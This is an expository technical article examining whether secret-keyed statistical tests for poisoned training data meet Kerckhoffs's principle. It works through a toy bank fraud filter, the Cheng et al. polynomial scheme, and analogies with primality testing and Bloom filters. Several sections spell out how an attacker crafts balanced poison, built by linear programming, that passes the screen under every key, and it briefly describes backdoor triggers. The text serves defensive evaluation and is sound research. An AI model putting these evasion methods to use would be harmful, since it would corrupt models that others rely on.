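# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret-key tests for poisoned training data

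## Kerckhoffs's principle, poisoned data and the claim to be judged

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short secret that sender and receiver share. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, says that the designer should make security depend only on the choice of keys and treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

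Some designers have applied the principle to machine learning. Developers often train models on data written by strangers, who can poison it by adding or altering records so that the trained model misbehaves in a way that suits them. One defence is a conformance test, which checks statistically whether new training data comes from the same distribution as reference data that the defender already treats as clean. An attacker who knows the test can write data that passes it. The designers therefore add a key, a random secret that selects one test from a publicly known family, and claim that the keyed test works even against an attacker who knows everything except the key.

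### Kerckhoffs's rules and Shannon's maxim

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. In January 1883 Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six conditions for a cipher that a whole army could use for years:

1. The cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematics.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm.
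3. The correspondents must be able to pass on the key and remember it without written notes, and to change it when they like.
4. The cipher must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The condition about enemy hands is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. By secrecy Kerckhoffs meant that of the tables, code dictionaries and machines, and he expressly excluded the key. The French army of his day relied on a code dictionary, and he objected that so many people held copies that one could be lost in any engagement, even without treason. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

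Kerckhoffs trusted key changes less than his reputation might suggest. Some officers argued that a breakable cipher was good enough, since the army could always change keys. Kerckhoffs agreed that a system must allow this, but called it "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign. Changing the key does not fix a weak method, whether it is a cipher or a test for poisoned data.

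In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon put the principle in a form that allows calculation. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family of possible transformations and the probability of each key. The enemy doesn't know which key the sender drew. Cryptographers call the short version, "the enemy knows the system", Shannon's maxim. Real enemies often know less, but Shannon argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because enemies eventually find out the system. He also showed that the same framework covers ignorance of the method. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher is in use, the type is part of the key. By that accounting, a defender who hides which of three well-known tests is running has a key with only three possible values, which gives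 little protection.

A key is a better thing to hide than a design, partly because it is short, so the defender has little to guard. It is also random, so knowing the designer's habits doesn't help an attacker guess it, and anyone can calculate the odds of a lucky guess (one in 2^128 for a key of 128 random bits). Nobody can calculate the chance that an outsider will work out a design. A leaked key is also easier to replace than a leaked design, which requires new engineering. Finally, when protection rests on keys, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it, as the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder explain in a passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends' *Friday Star Wars* (2005). Relying on a hidden design is called security through obscurity.

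### Poisoned training data

The rest of this section uses a toy example. A bank trains a fraud filter on past transfers, each labelled legitimate or fraudulent. The filter averages the amounts in each class and puts its threshold halfway between the two averages. The bank's trusted legitimate transfers are 10, 20, 30 and 40 euros, which average 25. Its known frauds are 80, 90, 100 and 110 euros, which average 95. The threshold is therefore 60, and the filter stops a fraudulent transfer of 70.

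Then four new legitimate transfers arrive: 25, 45, 130 and 140. Ordinary customers made the two small ones, and the attacker made the two large ones by moving money between accounts the attacker owns. The average of the legitimate class rises to 55, the threshold rises to 75, and the attacker's fraudulent transfer of 70 now goes through. The poison fraction, the share of the dataset that the attacker wrote or altered, is one half for the new batch. The attacker's two records are accurate, since both transfers are legitimate and the attacker only chose the amounts.

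The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning degrades a model on everything, targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning trains it to react to a hidden pattern, or trigger. In the simplest backdoor attack that *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the attacker puts a trigger into some training records and changes their labels to match. An early demonstration used digital stickers on pictures of stop signs. Attacks have also happened outside laboratories. NIST reports that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious mail would get past it.

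Defenders can train in a way that tolerates poison, or they can screen the data and remove the poison. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the keyed test, calls the first robustification and the second sanitizing. For the bank, tolerant training could be as simple as replacing averages with medians. The median of the eight legitimate transfers is 35, which puts the threshold at 65, so the filter still stops the transfer of 70. Screening would mean refusing all or part of the new batch before training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) adds a third defence, checks on the finished model.

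A keyed test is a form of screening. A screen can be a whole-dataset test, which accepts or rejects an entire batch, or a per-record filter, which accepts or rejects each record separately. The defender loses data either way. NIST finds that screening works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the poison is stealthy.

### Testing whether two samples match

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that the new batch and the reference data come from the same distribution. The tester computes a number from the data, called the test statistic, and then a p-value, which measures how unusual that number would be if the null hypothesis were true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed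 one, provided that every assumption behind the calculation holds. The tester fixes a cut-off in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the batch if the p-value is at or below it.

The false-alarm rate is how often the test rejects clean data, and the cut-off sets an upper limit on this rate. Power is how often the test rejects data that really differs from the reference. A stricter cut-off lowers both the false-alarm rate and the power.

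The Mann-Whitney test, which Cheng and colleagues used for their demonstration, depends only on the order of the values. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger...*, based it on a statistic called U. Frank Wilcoxon had published an equivalent test two years earlier. The test works as follows on the bank's numbers.

1. Merge the reference data (10, 20, 30, 40) with the new batch (25, 45, 130, 140) and sort: 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 45, 130, 140.
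2. Give each value its rank, from 1 to 8. The reference values get ranks 1, 2, 4 and 5, which add up to 12.
3. Subtract the smallest sum that four ranks can have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. This leaves U = 2.

U is the number of pairs in which the reference value is larger than the new one. Here U is 2 out of 16 possible pairs, because the reference values 30 and 40 both exceed the new value 25. If the two samples came from the same distribution, U would tend to be near 8.

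The p-value comes from counting arrangements. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight ranks belong to the reference data, and under the null hypothesis all 70 are equally likely. This holds for any distribution of amounts, as MathWorld's *Mann-Whitney U-Test* points out, so the bank doesn't need to know how its customers' transfers are distributed. Four arrangements give a U of 2 or less, and four more are equally extreme in the other direction. The p-value is therefore 8/70, or about 0.11, and the test accepts the batch even though half of it is poison.

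The small sample is part of the problem. With four values against four, the p-value falls below 0.05 only when the two samples do not overlap (2/70, about 0.03). More data would make the poison easier to detect. If each side had 25 records, and half of the new ones were poison that lies above every reference value, a typical U would be near 156. For samples of this size, U is approximately normal with mean n₀n₁/2 and standard deviation √(n₀n₁(n₀ + n₁ + 1)/12), where n₀ and n₁ are the sample sizes. Here the mean is 312.5 and the standard deviation about 51.5, so a U of 156 is about three standard deviations below the mean, which gives a p-value of about 0.002.

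But an attacker who knows the test can do better than this. Suppose the attacker writes the whole batch and submits 1, 2, 130 and 140. The reference values now have ranks 3, 4, 5 and 6, U is 8, and the p-value is 1, the highest possible value. The average of the legitimate class is still 46.6, the threshold is 70.8, and the transfer of 70 still goes through. Extra data does not help against this batch, because the test gains power with sample size only if values from one source tend to exceed values from the other, and the attacker has balanced high values against low ones to prevent this. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading a large p-value as evidence for the null hypothesis even when nobody is cheating, and an attacker may produce a very good match on purpose.

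### The claim as a game

The balanced batch works because the attacker can calculate the statistic beforehand, and a key is meant to prevent that. Cheng and colleagues claim that the key's secrecy "prevents the opponent from misleading the keyed test" into accepting a significantly tampered dataset. Cryptographers make such claims precise by turning them into a game with fixed rules. According to NIST, machine learning researchers use this kind of game to define an attacker's success at membership inference, which means finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data. For a keyed test, the game has four steps.

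1. The defender publishes the family of tests, the odds of each key, the cut-off, the reference data R and the training code.
2. The defender draws a key k at random and keeps it secret.
3. The attacker studies everything public and submits a harmful dataset S.
4. The defender runs T_k, the test that k selects, on R and S. The attacker wins if the test accepts.

The pass probability of S is the chance, over the random draw of the key, that the attacker wins with it:

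pass(S) = Pr[T_k accepts S, given R]

The test's security depends only on the secrecy of the key if pass(S) is negligible for every harmful S. In cryptography, "negligible" usually means roughly the odds of guessing a 128-bit key. Anyone selling a data test should be able to give a figure for pass(S) along with the false-alarm rate, because a useless test that rejects everything also has a pass probability of zero.

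To illustrate the definition with a toy family of tests, suppose the key is a number k, equally likely to be 0, 25, 50 or 100, and the test ranks amounts by their distance from k. Both earlier batches are harmful because each pushes the threshold above 70.

| Key k | Half-poisoned batch (25, 45, 130, 140) | Balanced batch (1, 2, 130, 140) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | accept | accept |
| 25 | accept | reject |
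| 50 | accept | reject |
| 100 | accept | accept |
| Pass probability | 1 | 1/2 |

The key does some good against the batch that the attacker tailored to the open test, but none against the cruder batch. Drawing k from a billion numbers would not change this, because no value of k completely separates those four amounts from the reference data. An attacker has to find the one right key to read a message under a good cipher, but can get past a keyed test with any dataset that passes under many keys. Attackers can take as long as they like to search for such a dataset using public information. The length of the key therefore doesn't measure how secure the test is. It is acceptable for each key to miss some harmful datasets, as long as no single harmful dataset passes under many keys.

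The designer also has to define "harmful" before the game starts. A usable definition refers to what the trained model does, which is one reason why the training code belongs among the things the attacker knows. For the bank this was easy, since a batch is harmful if it lifts the threshold above 70. Differing in distribution from the reference data doesn't make data harmful, because a new group of honest customers may differ a great deal and hurt nobody. The designer can't always define harm by features of the records either. NIST cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data unless one makes further assumptions about the attack. And if "harmful" means whatever the test rejects, the claim is true of every test and therefore useless for judging any of them.

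Keeping a key secret differs from hiding the whole method. A defender may also keep the test, the reference data and the training code confidential, and that may delay attackers for a while. But if the test's security depends on those secrets, the defender can't claim that it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. Reference data in particular resembles the French army's code dictionary because it is bulky, many people handle it, and it is expensive to replace. If a test fails once the attacker has a copy of the reference data, part of its security depended on keeping that data secret, not on the key.

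The claim depends on these conditions, which the following sections take up after a closer look at the test as its designers proposed it:

- Every harmful dataset that an attacker could construct fails under nearly all keys.
- The keyed test stops attacks that the same test would let through if the defender published the key.
- The amount of poison that does harm is large enough for a test on that much data to detect at a false-alarm rate the defender can live with.
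- The attacker cannot work out the key from accepted and rejected probes (data submitted to learn how the test behaves) before the defender changes it, a problem that keyed intrusion detectors have faced already.
- The rest of the training pipeline, including the behaviour of the finished model, does not reveal which data the defender kept.
- The reference data is itself free of poison.

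## The keyed test as proposed, and what its experiments showed

Cheng and colleagues first presented the keyed test in 2019 at NSS, a conference on network and system security. They began by breaking the open test. They drew a million reference values from N(0, 3), a normal distribution centred on 0 with a spread of 3, and set each of a million poison values to either −15 or 15 at random. Almost no reference value lies that far out, so the two samples are very different, but the Mann-Whitney test gave a p-value of 0.99, which means it detected no significant difference.

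The poison is balanced around the reference data, like the bank attacker's batch of 1, 2, 130 and 140. The paper's version uses random signs, which leave slightly more values on one side than on the other. By the Mann-Whitney formulas, a test with a 0.05 cut-off would catch such a batch about 11% of the time. An attacker can do slightly better by submitting exactly half a million of each value, which brings the p-value close to 1 every time.

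Cheng and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs and propose running the test in "a secret space unpredictable by the adversary", which a key selects.

### How the scheme works

1. The defender starts with a safe subset of the data, which the scheme simply assumes to be clean, and an unknown subset that has just arrived.
2. The defender draws several secret random polynomials, R₁ to R_ℓ. Together they are the key.
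3. The defender applies each polynomial to every value in both subsets.
4. The defender runs a Mann-Whitney test on each transformed pair, which gives ℓ p-values.
5. The defender combines these into one p-value by Stouffer's method and rejects the unknown subset if the result is close to zero.

The defender draws new coefficients before each use, so no key has to last beyond one batch.

Polynomials help because many of them reorder the values, and an attacker who doesn't know the new order can't balance the poison above and below the reference data. Suppose the bank subtracts 25, its reference average, from every amount. The reference values become −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the attacker's balanced batch becomes −24, −23, 105 and 115. If the secret polynomial is x², the reference values turn into 225, 25, 25 and 225, and the batch turns into 576, 529, 11,025 and 13,225. All the poison now lies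 above the reference data, so the p-value drops from 1 to 0.03 and the bank rejects the batch. If the polynomial is x³, the order doesn't change and the p-value stays at 1.

The scheme depends on the subtraction. In plain euros every amount is positive, and every polynomial that Cheng and colleagues allowed in their experiment would either keep these eight amounts in the same order or reverse it. Each polynomial would then give the same p-value as the open test, and the secret would be useless. The paper's demonstration avoids this problem because its data is already centred on 0. A defender with real data has to choose a centre and a scale first.

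A diagram in the paper shows the parts of the detector the attacker doesn't know in red, the parts they know in orange and the parts they control in blue. According to the paper's text, the key is secret and also hides the transformed values. The attacker controls the contents of the unknown subset. The type of transformation, the Mann-Whitney test and the rule for combining p-values are part of the specification, which Kerckhoffs's principle treats as public.

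The detector is a whole-dataset test that gives one result per batch, although the paper's introduction also mentions discarding single suspicious records. It uses only the data, so a developer can run it before any learning algorithm. The paper uses polynomials and the Mann-Whitney test as an example. Any smooth function could replace the polynomials, such as a B-spline (a curve made of joined polynomial pieces), provided that random draws yield "significantly different functions". Other two-sample tests could replace Mann-Whitney, including some that handle many dimensions.

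Cheng and colleagues also suggest keys for tests of random number generators. One such test scatters 8,000 points over a square and checks the smallest distance between any two. Someone who controls the generator and knows the test can make plainly non-random points pass. The tester could prevent this by secretly rearranging the square before measuring.

### Stouffer's method

Stouffer's method turns each p-value into a position on the standard normal curve, adds up the positions and divides by the square root of their number:

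z_i = Φ⁻¹(p_i)

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_ℓ) / √ℓ

Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below z, so its inverse turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0 and a p-value of 0.025 into −1.96. The combined p-value is Φ(Z). For example, nine individually unremarkable p-values of 0.2 each become −0.84, which gives a Z of −2.5 and a combined p-value of 0.006. The formula divides by √ℓ because the sum of ℓ independent standard normal values has variance ℓ. Dividing by ℓ would give −0.84 again, no stronger than a single p-value of 0.2.

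Samuel Stouffer and others introduced the method in a 1949 study of American soldiers. According to *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (Cousins, 2007), it appeared in "an obscure footnote", where they added three such values and divided the sum by √3 to test whether men with a better attitude were more likely to be promoted.

Cousins observes that the many methods of combining p-values differ mainly in how they rank two similar p-values against a high one paired with a low one. The choice of method matters a lot for a keyed test, because poison may get a very low p-value under one polynomial and a very high one under another. Cheng and colleagues preferred Stouffer's method to Pearson's because low p-values pull its result down faster, but high p-values pull it up just as strongly. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of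 Combining p-values*, point out that under Stouffer's method a 0 and a 1 combine to 0.5. If one polynomial gives 0.0001 and another gives 0.99, Stouffer's method returns 0.16, and the defender accepts the batch. Fisher's method, which is based on the product of the p-values, returns 0.001. Cheng and colleagues mention Fisher's method as a more conservative option but did not use it.

A single perfect match gives a p-value of exactly 1, whose position is plus infinity, so the combined p-value is also 1 whatever the other p-values are. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) calls this result absurd. The bank's batch is an example, since x² gave 0.03 and x³ gave 1.

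Larger samples don't fix this problem. Suppose there are 50 reference values from N(0, 1) and a batch with 25 values at −10 and 25 at 10. Any cubic of the kind the paper used leaves half of this poison on each side of the reference data, so its p-value is 1. A little under a quarter of the eligible polynomials are cubics, so a random draw of nine contains at least one about 90% of the time. By the formulas, the defender would then accept the batch whatever the other eight polynomials gave. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the software rounds a perfect match. A defender who knows about the problem can fix it by capping every p-value slightly below 1 or by using Fisher's method.

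Stouffer's formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but here they all run on the same values. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and point to methods for dependent p-values, which require the joint distribution and some numerical approximation. The error can be large. The polynomials x² and x⁴ always give the same p-value, because both rank values by their distance from 0. If all nine polynomials were duplicates like these, nine p-values of 0.29 would combine to just under 0.05, and the defender would reject 29% of clean batches while expecting to reject 5%. A real draw would contain fewer duplicates, so the error would be smaller. The defender can also avoid the independence assumption by pooling the two subsets, randomly reassigning the values a few thousand times, and checking how often the shuffled data gives a Z as low as the real one.

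### The experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested the scheme on reference data from N(0, 1). The poison again took only two values, −q and q, with q set to 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 in turn. Each run compared 50 reference values with 50 poison values, so the attacker had written the entire batch.

The key consisted of nine polynomials of degree 2 to 4, with each coefficient drawn from −1, 0 and 1. The researchers excluded lower degrees because a straight line leaves the ranks as they are or reverses them. These limits allow at most a few dozen polynomials that can give different p-values, though a key combines nine of them. The researchers also ran the test on the untransformed data for comparison. For each q, they did 1,000 runs with poison and 1,000 with an honest batch from N(0, 1), and plotted the p-values in ascending order.

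The paper counts an attack as successful if the defender accepts poison at least as often as honest data, and it measures this by comparing average p-values. The defence worked by that standard, since the combined p-values for poison stayed close to zero and those for honest data did not appear to change much. The paper concludes that keying gave the test "a significant level of immunity".

A calculation for a single polynomial shows where the immunity comes from. With x² and q = 1, the poison values −1 and 1 both become 1, so a reference value exceeds the poison if it was originally more than 1 away from 0. For a standard normal distribution, the chance of that is 0.317. If the two samples matched, the expected share would be 0.5. With 50 values in each sample, the Mann-Whitney formula gives this share a standard error of 0.058, so the poison's share is about 3.2 standard errors from 0.5.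 In the open test, the expected share for the same poison is 0.5, so there is no difference to detect.

The same calculation for other values of q gives the following picture for x². The last column assumes a cut-off of 0.05.

| Poison at | Expected share of reference values above the poison | Standard errors from 0.5 | Batches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 0.003 | 8.6 | nearly all |
| ±2 | 0.046 | 7.8 | nearly all |
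| ±1 | 0.317 | 3.2 | 86% |
| ±0.674 | 0.500 | 0 | 12% |
| ±0.5 | 0.617 | 2.0 | 55% |

Cheng and colleagues did not test poison placed at ±0.674. Half of all values from N(0, 1) lie within 0.674 of zero, so poison placed there is as balanced under x² as the original attack was under the open test. The same batch is also balanced under x⁴, which ranks values the same way as x², and under x³, which preserves their original order. An attacker who knows the family of polynomials can find 0.674 in a table of the normal distribution. The attacker in the experiment did not use the family, and only moved the attack on the open test closer to zero or further from it.

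### How far the results go

Cheng and colleagues report a weakness that they call saturation. When q is large, almost any polynomial leaves the poison at the extremes. Polynomials of odd degree leave half of it at each end and give a very high p-value, while those of even degree send all of it to one end, where the test catches it every time. As the poison moves outwards, the whole family therefore comes to act roughly like two polynomials, one odd and one even. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the defender must choose the polynomials or splines carefully, but they give no procedure for doing so.

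Saturation also makes the paper's measure of success misleading. Honest p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. If an attack gets a p-value near 1 under 40% of keys and near 0 under the rest, its average is about 0.4. The paper's measure would count this as a successful defence because 0.4 is below the honest average, even though the attack would get through 40% of the time. A rejection rate at a stated cut-off would have shown this, but the paper reports neither. It says only that the defender rejects when the combined p-value is about zero.

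A more basic limitation of the 1,000 runs is that Cheng and colleagues used the same nine polynomials in every run and for every q, changing only the data. In the scheme as described, the defender draws new polynomials every time, and a pass probability is a chance over that random draw of the key. The runs therefore measure how reliably one particular key catches this kind of poison, but don't estimate how many other keys would miss it.

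The setting was also very simple. Each record was a single number, but developers may train on images or documents with thousands of features, and a defender would have to decide which features to transform and how. The poison had two possible values and made up the whole batch. Nobody trained a model on the batch, so the experiment doesn't show whether one at ±0.5 would have done harm. The paper also warns that its scenario assumes learning is complete before testing starts, because an attacker who can alternate between the two may find out which data the defender kept.

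### Later work

No later paper appears to have attacked the scheme or tried it on real training data. The closest in title is Saini's *Nonparametric Keyed Hypothesis Tests Machine Learning Defense Against Poisoning Attacks* (2023). Its abstract follows Cheng and colleagues' abstract almost sentence by sentence and mentions no new experiment.

Research on open tests has gone further by including an adaptive attacker, which the keyed experiment lacked. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022) attacked six common tests, and an ensemble of them, on five benchmark datasets, and found that many of the tests have "severe adversarial vulnerabilities". Some of the attacks were ensemble attacks, which target several tests at once. Someone who knows a family of keyed tests but not the key faces much the same task. The paper's defence retrains the kernel, the function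 a test uses to measure how similar two records are, and does not use a key.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports error rates for a statistical poison test on realistic data. It used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, and GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images. For each, it measured how often the test missed poison and how often it raised a false alarm, using 500 poisoned and 500 clean held-out samples. The test also detected Witches' Brew, an attack that changes very few training records and makes the model misclassify a chosen image that the attacker never altered. That evaluation used 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for a keyed test.

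## Checking that harmful data fails under most keys

The first condition is that every harmful dataset fails under nearly all keys. The designer therefore has to limit the pass probability of even the harmful dataset most likely to pass. A low average across harmful datasets isn't enough, because the attacker will look for one with a better than average chance of passing.

Cheng and colleagues note that keyed protections already existed for other yes-or-no problems. Two of the papers they cite deal with prime numbers and set membership, where mathematicians have proved limits of this kind.

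### Prime numbers

Some encryption methods need large primes, and a program may have to accept one from a server it doesn't trust. If the number is secretly composite (a product of smaller numbers), whoever constructed it may be able to read the encrypted traffic. Most software checks such numbers with the Miller-Rabin test:

1. Take the odd number n and write n − 1 as 2^e × d, with d odd.
2. Draw a random base a between 1 and n − 1.
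3. Divide a^d by n and keep the remainder. If it is 1 or n − 1, accept.
4. Otherwise keep squaring the remainder (modulo n), up to e − 1 times, and accept if n − 1 appears. If it never does, n is composite.

A prime passes with every base, but a composite passes only with some. For example, 91 is composite because it is 7 × 13. Since 90 is 2 × 45, the test depends on the remainder when a^45 is divided by 91, where a is the base. Base 2 leaves 57, which exposes 91 as composite. Base 10 leaves 90, so 91 passes. Of the 90 bases, 18 let it pass.

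*Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general limit, which Monier and Rabin proved. For every odd composite n except 9, at most φ(n)/4 bases let n pass, where φ(n) counts the numbers below n that share no factor with it except 1. At least three quarters of the bases therefore expose n, and the probability that it passes with t independent random bases is at most (1/4)^t, or 2^-80 for 40 rounds.

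If the number stands for the dataset and the bases for the key, this meets the first condition. The limit holds even if an attacker with full knowledge of the test and unlimited computing power designed the number.

It does depend on the bases being random, and on the software using enough of them. Albrecht and colleagues constructed composites to fool widely used software libraries, with these results for t rounds of testing:

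| Library | How it chose bases | Documented chance of accepting a composite | Highest chance achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | At random, with fewer rounds for larger numbers | Below 2^-80 | 1/16 |
| GNU GMP | From a random number generator with a fixed starting state | (1/4)^t | 1, for up to 15 rounds |
| Mini-GMP | From a fixed formula | (1/4)^t | 1, for up to 101 rounds |
| JSBN | At random from the primes below 1,000 | Below (1/2)^t | 1, for any number of rounds |

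OpenSSL chose its bases at random but ran only two rounds on numbers of 1,300 bits or more. Two rounds are enough for a number that the software generated itself, because a random composite of that size very rarely passes. An attacker can instead multiply two primes of the form 2x + 1 and 4x + 1, where x is odd. For example, x = 3 gives 7 × 13 = 91. Large numbers of this form pass with almost a quarter of all bases, so they pass both rounds about one time in 16. OpenSSL's documented error rate was correct for random numbers but too low by a factor of about 2^76 for these.

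GNU GMP chose its bases with a pseudorandom generator that always started in the same state, so the bases depended only on the number under test and an attacker could calculate them in advance. Albrecht and colleagues used 33,885 core-hours to find a 1,024-bit composite that always passes 15 rounds, the lowest number described as reasonable in the library's documentation.

JSBN, a JavaScript library, is the closest parallel to the polynomial test. It drew its bases unpredictably, but from a public list of only 168 primes. Albrecht and colleagues used a known method to construct a 4,279-bit composite that passes with every prime on the list, so running more rounds doesn't help. The attack works because the list is so short, whereas the proof requires random bases from the whole range up to n.

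Massimo and Paterson's *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* responds to such failures with a test whose stated guarantee covers all inputs, so developers don't need to know where a number came from. The documentation of a keyed data test should also state whether the test's error rate holds for any poison or only for the kinds the designer tried.

### Set membership

A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set. When queried, it always returns yes for a member, and it returns yes for a non-member with some small probability ε, called the false-positive rate. An email provider could use one to store a list of approved senders. The usual analysis assumes that queries don't depend on earlier results, but a spammer can choose queries based on earlier results by sending messages to their own account and checking which ones arrive.

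*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) describes the problem as a game. The attacker chooses the set, the defender builds the filter with secret randomness, and the attacker makes up to t queries, choosing each after seeing the previous results. The attacker then names an item that is not in the set and has not been queried, and wins if the filter classifies it as in the set.

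Naor and Yogev's defence scrambles every item with a keyed pseudorandom permutation before storing it or looking it up. The permutation gives each item a different output, and nobody without the key can feasibly tell it from a random rearrangement. Block ciphers such as AES are practical examples. Naor and Yogev prove that if pseudorandom permutations exist, any Bloom filter with m bits of memory and a false-positive rate of ε can be converted into one that uses m + λ bits, where λ is the length of the key. No efficient attacker can then win against the converted filter with a probability noticeably above ε, even after any number of questions that is polynomial in λ and the size of the set.

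The proof first considers a filter that uses a truly random permutation. The attacker's final item is new, so the permutation sends it to a random place that no earlier answer has revealed. The filter returns yes there with probability at most ε, the same bound as for an item chosen without querying the filter. The real filter uses a keyed permutation instead. If the attacker did noticeably better against the real filter, anyone could use that attacker to tell the keyed permutation from a random one, which the proof assumes nobody can do.

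This fully satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, since the filter stays secure even if the attacker obtains its entire memory apart from the key. But the pass probability is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. If ε is 1%, a guess succeeds 1% of the time, and the theorem only ensures that choosing queries cleverly doesn't raise that rate. Naor and Yogev also prove that cryptography is necessary here, because if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) don't exist, an efficient attacker can defeat any Bloom filter that saves a meaningful amount of memory.

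A learned Bloom filter is closer to a machine learning detector. A trained model first estimates whether an item belongs to the set, and an ordinary filter checks the items that the model rejects. This saves memory, but the filter doesn't check the items that the model accepts. An attacker can therefore take an item that the model wrongly accepts and make small changes to it to get more false positives. In *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters*, Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024) prevent this by using the model only to choose which of two filters, each with its own key, makes the final decision. They prove that an efficient attacker can't push the false-positive rate noticeably above ε, even with access to the model.

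This holds even if the attacker has poisoned the model's training data, but only because the proof doesn't assume the model is accurate. The theorem covers only the false-positive rate of a membership check. Poison could still make the model useless for sorting items, and the theorem doesn't show that a model can recognise bad data. The keyed filters can overrule the model because they store a record of exactly which items belong. A defender screening new training data has no such record, since nobody has seen most honest new data before.

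### The polynomial test

Cheng and colleagues did not calculate the probability that the worst dataset passes their polynomial test. The following calculation is new and uses the same setting as their experiment, with reference data from N(0, 1).

Each polynomial has five coefficients, and each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3^5 = 243 possibilities. Nine of them have a degree below 2, and Cheng and colleagues excluded those, so 234 are left. Adding a constant to a polynomial doesn't change the order of its values, so the 234 fall into 78 groups of three. Multiplying by −1 reverses the order, which makes no difference to a two-sided test. That leaves 39 distinct tests. (Five of these repeat the order of another, as x⁴ repeats that of x².)

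A key consists of nine polynomials, so there are 234^9 possible keys, or about 2^71. But a dataset that comfortably passes all 39 tests will pass under every key, just as the special composite passes with every prime on JSBN's list.

To pass all the tests, the attacker wants the expected share of reference values above the poison to be 0.5 under every polynomial, as it is for honest data. The two-value poison at −0.6745 and 0.6745, which was not part of the experiment, achieves this for both x and x², and for six more of the 39 polynomials, including x³, x³ − x and x⁴.

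Other polynomials still catch this poison. Under x⁴ − x², both poison values end up almost at the bottom of the ranking, the expected share is 0.96, and the test rejects nearly every batch of 50. The attacker can fix this by using one more value. If a quarter of the records are at 0 and the rest are split evenly between −0.96 and 0.96, the shares are:

| Polynomial | Expected share of reference values above the poison |
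|---|---|
| x, x³, x³ − x | 0.500 |
| x², x⁴, x⁴ + x² | 0.503 |
| x⁴ − x² | 0.498 |
| x² + x, x² − x | 0.494 |
| x³ + x² − x | 0.361 |

With 50 values in each sample, only the last of these is far enough from 0.5 for the test to detect. The three-value poison is nearly balanced under 11 of the 39 polynomials, and adding more values can balance it under the rest.

To see why, let s_k(y) be the share of honest values that rank above y under polynomial k. If the attacker uses the values y₁, y₂, … in the proportions w₁, w₂, …, the expected share is

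w₁ s_k(y₁) + w₂ s_k(y₂) + …

Once the attacker has picked the values, this is linear in the proportions. Setting it to 0.5 for all 39 polynomials gives 39 linear equations, and the proportions must also add up to 1. A solution must exist because the honest distribution satisfies every equation. By Carathéodory's theorem, an average of points in 39 dimensions is also a weighted average of at most 40 of them, so 40 values are enough to balance every polynomial at once. The attacker can find the values and proportions with linear programming software, without the key.

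The attacker also wants the data to do harm, and many harmful batches satisfy the equations. Suppose the model uses the average of its training data, like the bank's fraud filter, and consider only the polynomials x and x² for now. In a batch of 80 records, the attacker could put 8 at 1,000, 45 at −0.589 and 27 at 0.589. The expected share is 0.5 under both polynomials, but the batch averages about 100, compared with 0 for honest data.

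The same approach works against all 39 polynomials. Because the honest distribution covers every possible value, the equations leave enough slack for the attacker to place a small share of the batch at one extreme value and rebalance with the rest. That share may be much smaller than a tenth, but the attacker can compensate by moving the extreme value further out. Ranks don't show how far out it is, so the attacker can raise the average as high as they like. A limit on the size of records would restrict the damage, but that is a separate defence that needs no key.

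Even when the expected share is balanced, the share can vary more from batch to batch than it does for honest data, so the test may reject poison more often than it rejects honest data. But for two large samples of equal size, the variance is at most 1.5 times the honest value, so a single polynomial with a cut-off of 0.05 rejects at most about 11% of balanced batches (slightly more if many values are tied). If all nine polynomials in a key reached that limit and gave independent results, the combined test would still reject only about one batch in five, whereas the first condition requires nearly all keys to reject.

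The rules of the game make the reference data public, so an attacker can do better still by solving the equations for the actual reference values instead of the distribution they came from. This removes the element of chance and leaves only the error from rounding the proportions to whole records. With 10,000 records on each side and at most 40 different poison values, rounding moves each result by no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Every polynomial then gives a p-value of around 0.8 or higher, and Stouffer's method combines nine of those into a p-value above 0.99, so the defender accepts the batch under every possible key.

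Nobody has run this attack in full. A small batch would be harder to balance, because rounding matters more with 50 records than with 10,000. But the family of polynomials that Cheng and colleagues used in their experiment fails the first condition. Drawing new polynomials for every batch, or using more per key, would not help, because the attack already covers every polynomial in the family.

### Scrambling and tolerance

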